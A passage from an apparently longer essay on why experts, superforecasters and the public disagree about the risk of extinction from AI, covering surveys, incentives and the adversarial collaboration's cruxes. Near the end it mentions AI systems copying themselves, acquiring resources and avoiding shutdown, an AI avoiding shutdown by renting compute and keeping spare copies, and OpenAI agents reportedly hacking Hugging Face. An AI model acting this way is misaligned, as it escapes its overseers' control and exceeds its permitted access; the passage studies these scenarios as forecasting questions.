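The researchers also found some bias in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates of the risk than others, but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond.

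AI Impacts' results are also weak evidence against the idea that study greatly raises concern, because the researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were at most somewhat higher. If years of study multiply the odds a person gives for catastrophe by six, a lot of thought might be expected to make a larger difference than the survey found. But many of these researchers may have thought mainly about jobs or inequality and never read the arguments about loss of control.

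The University College London survey asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only about 3% named existential risk. This apparently much lower concern doesn't necessarily conflict with AI Impacts' results, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may worry more about misinformation if they think it is certain to do harm. The University College London survey also had a response rate of about 4%, so its respondents could be even less typical than AI Impacts'.

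*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A small majority like this is much more sensitive to who responds than AI Impacts' median is. If 55% of respondents favoured a slowdown or stop, but people with that view were one and a half times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be only 45%. People can also want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so their support for one doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

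### Experts outside their own field

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides another test, because its experts also made forecasts about hazards they didn't study. If knowledge of AI explains why AI experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters, experts on nuclear weapons and diseases should have given estimates of AI risk close to the superforecasters'.

Experts in other fields gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between superforecasters and experts in other fields is about four fifths of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The samples were small, so that fraction could be well off, but specialist knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain most of the difference.

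The general existential risk experts had the highest median estimate, at 4.75%. They often know the arguments about AI well, so their estimate could be a result of study. Selection could equally explain it, since few people would devote a career to studying human extinction if they thought it had almost no chance of happening.

Selection could also explain why people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others, if they entered these fields because they think civilisation is fragile. But some knowledge may apply to every hazard, such as an understanding of how complex systems fail. A biosecurity expert who has studied how badly governments handle outbreaks could reasonably doubt that they would handle AI well.

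Involvement in effective altruism may also contribute to the gap. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters.

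Those shares don't show how much of the gap the movement could explain. That also depends on whether the experts who attended gave higher estimates than those who didn't. Suppose 42 out of every 100 AI experts had attended a meetup, and all 42 gave estimates in the top half of the group. The other 58 would then be the 50 people in the bottom half and eight from the top half, so their median would be around the 29th lowest of the 100 answers. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, so the 29th lowest answer could be close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which would remove nearly the whole gap. But if attendance were unrelated to people's estimates, the median of those who hadn't attended would still be 3%.

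Comparing attendees and non-attendees within each group would narrow this range, but it wouldn't separate knowledge from selection, because effective altruism meetups attract people who already worry about catastrophes, and people also learn the arguments about AI there.

### Following people before and after

The best evidence would come from asking people for their estimates before they choose a career, and again for years afterwards. Suppose a study found that students who later entered AI safety started at 15%, while their classmates started at 5%. Three years later, the entrants had reached 25% and the others were still at 5%. On the log-odds scale, about two thirds of the final gap would have existed before anyone entered the field, and about a third developed later.

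Such a study would need to be large. If it followed 300 AI researchers and 2% of them moved into safety work each year, it would have only six new entrants after the first year. The nearest existing project is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which has surveyed experts repeatedly since June 2025. Its participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Researchers could use those explanations to see whether people who change their estimates do so after learning something specific. But most of the participants had already chosen their careers when they joined, so the panel can't show what they believed before choosing.

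Random selection would separate the effect of studying AI risk from the effect of who chooses to study it. If a course on AI risk has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and later survey those who got in and those who didn't. Because chance decided who attended, a lasting difference between the groups would have to come from the course. The result would apply only to people interested enough to apply, so researchers could also pay randomly chosen sceptics to study the best arguments on both sides for several months.

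Even a large increase in worry after such a course could mean that people had adopted the views of their teachers or new friends, rather than learned something true. Researchers could check this by also asking for forecasts about AI that resolve within a year or two. If the people who took the course became more worried and made more accurate forecasts than those who lost the lottery, they had probably learned something about AI. If only their worry increased, conformity would be a more likely explanation.

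## Whether values, loyalties and incentives move the estimates

People who know the same facts can judge a danger differently because of where they work, what they value or whom they trust. Researchers have studied these influences much more closely for chemicals and nuclear waste than for human extinction.

### Employers and professions

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes a survey of 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon (first published in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus). Toxicologists rely heavily on animal tests to find out whether a chemical is dangerous. One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (*Evaluating Chemical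 Risks*, 1996). The table shows the share of toxicologists who agreed.

| Survey | Toxicologists | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the least likely to agree in all three countries, but they didn't distrust animal tests in general. American industry toxicologists trusted such tests slightly more than their colleagues did, and in Canada between 68% and 72% of each group agreed that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict human reactions. The industry toxicologists were more sceptical than the others only when a test found cancer, a result that could hurt their employers.

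The British results are harder to explain by loyalty to an employer. Trust fell from 52% to 30% among industry toxicologists when the question mentioned evidence of cancer, but it also fell from 50% to 35% among government toxicologists, who had no products to sell. Most of the British toxicologists also had a scientific reason to doubt such evidence, since they thought animal studies overestimate the risk to people because the animals receive much larger doses. The gap between industry and universities in Britain was only about 10 percentage points, and if the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

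The groups also differed in other ways. In Britain, women made up 38% of the university toxicologists but only 23% of those in industry, and women gave higher risk ratings for almost every hazard. Industry toxicologists had more experience testing products. People who distrust chemicals may also avoid working for companies that make them. Slovic and colleagues concluded that employers make a difference but that nobody had yet separated the causes.

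Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Training could explain this, since biologists know more about what radiation does to the body and engineers know more about how to contain it. But whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those at federal organisations, private laboratories or business consultancies.

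These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large. In a sample of 1,011 people, even a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the usual 5% level, but it accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in people's answers.

### Values and views of society

Some people seem to find the world more dangerous in general. The Canadian toxicologists rated 38 hazards, and for 96% of the possible pairs, those who rated one hazard higher also tended to rate the other higher. Ratings of nuclear power plants correlated at 0.50 with ratings of chemical pollution, and at 0.32 with ratings of street drugs. Knowledge of reactors can't explain the link with street drugs. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the others. Part of this pattern may arise because some people choose high numbers on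 any scale.

The toxicologists who saw more danger were also slightly more likely to think that people in authority abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) and that a more equal society would have fewer problems (0.20). Their general sense of danger was only weakly correlated (0.24) with their technical judgements of how toxic an unnamed chemical was after reading a summary of the tests, and accounted for about 6% of the variation in those judgements.

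Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists' views of risk as well as the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Everyone who estimates the probability of human extinction is working at those limits.

One explanation is the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's beliefs about nature tend to match the kind of society they prefer, because those beliefs help to justify it (*Cultural theory and political philosophy*). Someone who thinks nature is fragile, for example, will favour strict precautions. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) similarly proposed that some influential Americans worried about nuclear power partly because they objected to American society more broadly.

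Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested a related idea, cultural cognition, in experiments. In 2011 they showed about 1,500 American adults a description of a fictional scientist with excellent credentials, and varied the scientist's conclusions. When the scientist called climate change a serious danger, people who favoured equality and community were over 60 percentage points more likely to accept the scientist as an expert than people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. When the scientist played down the danger, the second group was more likely to do so.

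Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out that experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because people with different politics also start with different beliefs. Someone who already has good reason to think the climate is warming can reasonably doubt the competence of a scientist who denies it. Similarly, someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.01% may each think less of the other's favourite experts even if neither is loyal to a group.

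Kahan's best-known finding comes from an experiment he and his colleagues ran with about 1,100 people. Those who were best with numbers were the most politically divided when they interpreted data on gun control, which suggested that skilled people use their skill to defend their side. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. It is therefore doubtful that skill with probabilities makes forecasters more prone to this bias.

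Professional training may reduce the influence of values, but only on questions within the profession. In another of Kahan's studies, American judges largely agreed about legal problems whatever their values, but divided over climate change much as the public did. Estimating the risk of extinction from a virus requires judging both how fast it would spread and whether governments would contain it. If Kahan's finding holds for other professions, a virologist's values should affect the first judgment less than the second.

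### Expecting the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues studied how Americans' beliefs about the end of the world affect their responses to global risks. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey of 1,409 American adults. About a third believed the world would end within their lifetime.

That third can't be compared directly with estimates of human extinction, because some believers see the end of the world as a divine event that leads to something better. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Americans surveyed gave a median probability of 5% that humans would go extinct within 100 years.

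Billet and colleagues measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine power will cause it, how much control the participant has over it, and whether it will be good or bad (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI.

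Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, considered these risks more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a large part of the national budget on prevention. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, and the researchers could not explain this combination.

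The survey doesn't show that beliefs about the end of the world cause any of these opinions. Someone could equally conclude that the end is near because they already think nuclear war and climate change are severe threats. People in Billet's survey who thought the end was near were more willing to support drastic action. Yet in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, he suggests that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to prevent one, which may be true of some of them.

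Politics was fairly weakly related to these beliefs. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that political orientation explained less than 6% of the variation, and gender and ethnicity less than 2% each. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on how end-times beliefs relate to views of climate change as mixed. Some young American evangelicals, for instance, see the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

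Party also makes little difference to what Americans expect from AI, according to a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Group | AI will have a negative impact on the US over 10 years | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| People who had not used AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
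| Heavy users of AI | 29% | 63% |

The five-point gap between the parties' expectations could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point gap on regulation could not. Partisans' values seem to affect what they want the government to do more than what they expect to happen. This may not hold for extinction, since YouGov found that liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

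Studies have found some links between personality and attitudes to AI. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, and most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI, while more agreeable people had more favourable ones. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tools, tested whether 12 traits predicted people's average level of concern across 16 possible problems with AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted it, and the traits that did not included political views and religiosity.

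Personality could bias optimists too. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces a measure of excessive optimism about AI and tests it on 543 people. But people's scores overlapped strongly with their answers to simple questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively, so the measure may mostly identify people who like AI. Calling their optimism excessive also assumes that the dangers are real.

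These studies measured attitudes, and a person can dislike AI without thinking it will kill everyone. Coleman and colleagues asked for probabilities. They expected lower estimates in China than in the United States, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more optimistic about the future. The median was higher in China, at 15% compared with 5% in the United States, but the difference was not statistically significant in samples of 143 and 185 people.

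Coleman and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether people choose a probability to fit their priorities. They gave some of 568 Americans a short training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The trained group's median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% for the others. But both groups gave preventing extinction the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare. If people chose their estimates to justify their priorities, the trained group should also have given preventing extinction a lower priority.

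A probability can also have no effect on people. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and thinks most people would refuse it. Some AI researchers give a similar figure for AI, yet development continues. Wiggins attributes this to people judging risks by how frightening they feel. A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the 10% figure.

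### Copying other people's estimates

Agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. Those millions of people had not each investigated the question, so their agreement was very weak evidence.

An information cascade happens when people follow earlier judgements and set aside their own evidence. It can develop in a few steps:

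1. Two researchers study a hazard separately. One publishes an estimate of 2% and the other 18%.
2. A third person has only a vague opinion, so they publish the average, 10%.
3. A fourth person averages the three published figures and also gets 10%.
4. By the time 20 people have published estimates, 18 of them have said 10%.

Someone who treated the 20 estimates as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which makes the average look very precise. The standard error based on only the two researchers who did the work is 8 points. Nobody in this example was careless. The third person was probably right to trust two studies over a vague opinion, but nobody else learned whatever that person did know.

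Partial copying reduces the average's reliability less than full copying does. If each person gave equal weight to the earlier average and to their own new evidence, the average of 20 estimates would be about as reliable as the average of 10 independent ones.

Researchers who assess existential risk reuse one another's numbers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took numbers from the 2008 Oxford survey, Barrett and colleagues from Hellman, and the Lancet Commission from the 2022 tournament. They were open about this, but anyone who lists all these assessments side by side will count some opinions twice.

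Individuals also defer to one another. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that he himself put the risk from AI above 50%, but that he gave 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people he knew. Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. Some effective altruists recommend stating two numbers, one based only on a person's own reasoning and one that also accounts for others' opinions. Researchers could then average the first kind without counting anyone's opinion twice, but most published lists of p(doom) don't separate the two kinds.

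There is less evidence of a cascade within whole communities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often discuss forecasts together, and the organisers had shown participants earlier expert estimates. Yet estimates of the probability of extinction from AI varied widely among both the superforecasters and the AI experts. If most people had copied a common figure, their answers would have been much closer together. Answers from AI language models, which learned from much of the same text, did cluster more closely. Smaller groups of people could still have copied one another.

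The evidence about AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Samuel Marks has the impression that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff. If so, experience could make people more worried, or junior employees could learn to share their managers' views. A company could test this by asking new employees for an anonymous estimate on their first day and again a year later, and comparing those who work closely with worried managers with those who don't.

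### Who gains from a high or low estimate

People on every side of the debate have something to gain from their position. The table separates what is known about each incentive from what people suspect.

| Incentive | Probable effect on estimates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk researchers depend on donors who consider the danger serious | Higher | The dependence is real, but its effect on estimates is conjecture |
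| AI companies want investors to think their products are powerful | Higher | Conjecture, though sceptical researchers suspect it |
| Companies want to avoid regulation, lawsuits and losing customers | Lower | Indirect, from surveys of toxicologists |
| Academics fear that colleagues will think them alarmist | Lower | Reports from a small number of interviews |
| Campaigners need the public to act | Higher | Conjecture |

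Some of what donors have done doesn't fit well with the theory that they pay for high estimates. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, then paid superforecasters to assess it. Their median estimate was a fifth of his original one, and he published their result. Donors could still have a subtler effect by hiring people who are already worried, while the rest find work elsewhere.

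Contrary to the publicity theory, commercial motives can't have created the fear of extinction from AI, because the fear came first. Researchers at the Oxford conference put the risk at 5% in 2008, when nobody was selling anything like today's systems. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. Commercial motives may still influence which fears a company chooses to publicise.

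AI companies also differ from the chemical companies in the toxicology surveys. A chemical that causes cancer is a worse product, so the industry benefits from doubt about the evidence. An AI system that could take over the world sounds like a very capable product, but also like one that governments should restrict. A company could therefore gain or lose from a high estimate, and it is hard to predict which way commercial interests would push employees' views. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, for example, led AI research at Meta for years and then founded his own AI company.

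Campaigners have a reason to give high figures. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority, and the median answer was 30%. A campaigner who believes that 3% is more than enough might be tempted to exaggerate. Nobody has shown that campaigners do this, and PauseAI mostly quotes other people's figures.

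### What a motive can show

Explaining why someone believes an estimate does not show that the estimate is wrong. Tobacco companies paid scientists who doubted that smoking causes lung cancer, but the death rate among smokers, not the payments, proved those scientists wrong.

A person's motives change how much their opinion counts as evidence. Suppose an independent researcher would report a high risk 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low. Their report of a high risk then favours a high risk over a low one by 4 to 1. If another researcher, whose job depends on the danger, would report a high risk 95% of the time if it is high and 80% of the time if it is low, the same report favours a high risk by only about 1.2 to 1.

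The difference grows as more people agree. If five independent researchers all report a high risk, their reports favour that conclusion by about 1,000 to 1. If the five have the same incentive, the ratio is only 2.4 to 1. Agreement among researchers with the same incentive is therefore close to worthless as evidence of a high risk, but it isn't evidence of a low one. To show that the risk is low, a critic would need to find a mistake in their argument or better evidence about the hazard.

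Opinions that go against a person's interests deserve more weight. If the researcher whose job depends on the danger reports a *low* risk, that favours the low figure by 4 to 1, since they would do so 20% of the time if the risk is low and only 5% of the time if it is high. By the same reasoning, Jacob Coxon's warning counts for somewhat more because he gave up shares by leaving Anthropic. The arithmetic requires a guess about how strongly each incentive affects people, and people can easily guess that the other side's incentives are stronger.

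## What happens when opposed groups argue

If two groups disagree only because each knows things the other doesn't, they should agree once they share what they know. Suppose Ruth and Omar both start by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ruth finds evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. Omar finds evidence that is half as likely if it is coming, so his odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. When they pool their evidence, each triples the original odds and then halves them, and both reach about 14%.

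The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs must have the same estimate if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they never exchange their evidence.

Real people rarely meet these conditions. They would have to start with the same beliefs, agree on how much each piece of evidence counts, and trust each other's reports. They would also have to put their evidence into words, which is hard for someone whose view comes from years of experience.

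Different starting beliefs are enough to keep people disagreeing. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both see evidence that is 10 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The first moves to 1% and the second to 71%. They gave the evidence the same weight and neither made a mistake, but the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 70.

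### Four months of argument

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Ruth and Omar did. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They explain the extreme long-range forecasts of the strongest believers in AI risk in the same way.

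This explanation applies equally to sceptics, since nobody will soon be able to check a confident forecast that humanity will be safe in 2100. It could explain why neither side changed its view, but it doesn't show which side was wrong.

Some people blamed weak engagement instead. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) collects several of these criticisms. Damien Laird, a participant, noticed that teams wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey admitted he was unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

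### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the weak-engagement explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

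The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Members of the two groups also debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

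They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than most, covering only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end, so the gap narrowed by about 7% on a logarithmic scale.

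Even this small change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six mentioned regulation or the growing public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned about without the debate. Only two gave reasons that clearly came from the debate or from new evidence about past extinctions.

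Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other group had written. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. But weak engagement is a much less plausible explanation than it was after the tournament.

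As in the tournament, the difficulty of killing people in remote places doesn't explain most of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. It is useful only if there is also a real chance that it will be answered in a way that surprises them.

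Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and would move to 30% if a certain event happened by 2030 and to 5% if it didn't. Let *c* be the chance they give the event. Their present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

0.10 = 0.30*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*)

This gives *c* = 0.20, so they should expect a 20% chance that their estimate will rise to 30% and an 80% chance that it will fall to 5%. If they thought the two changes equally likely, their average future estimate would be 17.5%, and they would have no good reason to say 10% today.

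A simple score is the average size of the change, which here is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic score instead, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%. For a change from *a* to *b*, the score is:

D = *b* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *b*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

Moving from 10% to 30% scores 0.154, and moving from 10% to 5% scores 0.017. Their chances are 20% and 80%, so the weighted average is 0.044. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.325 on average, so this crux is worth about 14% as much as knowing the outcome.

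An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. If an event would raise someone's estimate from 10% to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, learning whether it happens is worth about 0.5% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

McCaslin and colleagues used this kind of score to test questions from their interviews about AI risk. They asked people to name a plausible event that would change their estimate, and could then ask what would change it further if that event happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events and the estimates that would follow from them. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how the outcome of each would affect their view.

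They then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best questions was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's adults from voting. It scored 3.6% of what perfect knowledge would score, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

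The comparison favours the interviews because the people who wrote the popular questions weren't trying to predict extinction. The eight raters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk and made their forecasts quickly. Experts concerned about AI risk put more value on questions about whether researchers had aligned AI.

### The cruxes the two groups found

Participants and organisers in the adversarial collaboration proposed about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows some that resolve by 2030. The last column gives each crux's expected effect on the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, using a logarithmic measure.

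| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Expected effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% | Closes 5% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% | Closes 2% |
| The computing needed for top AI performance falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% | Closes 1% |
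| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% | Widens 2% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | 0.1% | 20% | Widens 7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% | Widens 10% |

The best crux was whether METR, a group that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find such abilities. For a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, finding them would widen the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If testers didn't find them, the gap would shrink to 19 points. The pair thought this result more likely, so they could expect to move about one point closer on average.

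This crux would therefore bring the groups' estimates closer mainly if nothing alarming happened. If something alarming did happen, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

Each group would learn most from seeing its own side change its mind. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all in response to those researchers, so trust in the other side's reasoning, one of the conditions for agreement, was largely missing.

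The groups could still be closer in 2030 than these figures suggest, because several cruxes may resolve in the same direction. Nobody asked participants how they would respond to combinations of events. The effects can't simply be added up, because AI is more likely to improve quickly in a world where it can copy itself.

Conditional forecasts like these are also unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering two increasingly severe AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. After about an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Some may have concluded that early disasters would provoke a strong response.

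One crux has already been resolved, because its list of mathematical problems included the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so they forecast AI progress better on this question. In the tournament, the experts had forecast all four AI results better.

The median concerned participant had expected to lower their estimate to 20% if AI solved one of these problems. A follow-up survey could check whether people change their minds as they predict. They may not, because concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project in response to political attention to AI.

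Another crux was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking without being told to. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. This may also have happened. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that counts only if OpenAI then tried to disable the system.

The alignment researchers' crux looks less likely to be met, because the five include Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, who all warned publicly about AI in 2026. These warnings don't settle the matter, since a person can halve their estimate and still be worried.

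The question about METR's tests stays open until the end of 2030, and people may still disagree about the answer then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that an AI system could "avoid shutdown" by renting computers from several companies and keeping spare copies of itself, or by breaking into secure private computing centres, which is much harder.

### Agreement over a thousand years

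A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The institute then asked about extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

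These are medians, so the periods don't add up exactly to the total. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

Widening the range of outcomes did more to bring the estimates together than lengthening the period. The concerned group's final estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider range of outcomes by the same date, its estimate was less than five times the sceptics', and extending the period to a thousand years reduced that ratio to 1.3.

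Groups can also give similar totals while fearing different outcomes. For the period to 2100, the sceptics' medians for three kinds of extinction add up to only 0.06%, but they put a 4% chance on people misusing AI in ways that greatly reduce wellbeing. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, and its median for that kind of misuse was 2%. The sceptics' 7.6% therefore mostly reflects outcomes in which people survive with much lower wellbeing, while extinction accounts for much of the concerned group's 35%.

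Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The dispute is largely about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, while the concerned group gave 4%. Concerned participants expected capable AI to speed up its own development and to act through people and computers without needing robots.

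The two groups' forecasts rest on different starting assumptions. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought it extraordinary that humanity would die out after surviving for so long, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary that humanity would keep flourishing beside something more intelligent. One concerned participant observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. Eli Lifland raised the same difference in framing about Carlsmith's report.

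Questions about single events may not reveal differences this deep. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities, as the superforecasters did with Carlsmith's premises.

Narrower questions about AI seem to divide people less. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive says superforecasters and domain experts have so far tended to agree fairly well about how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks.

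### An audience at Harvard

People who haven't already taken a side may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

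*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the answer ranges were wide. The average rose by only about six percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates, and six lowered them.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
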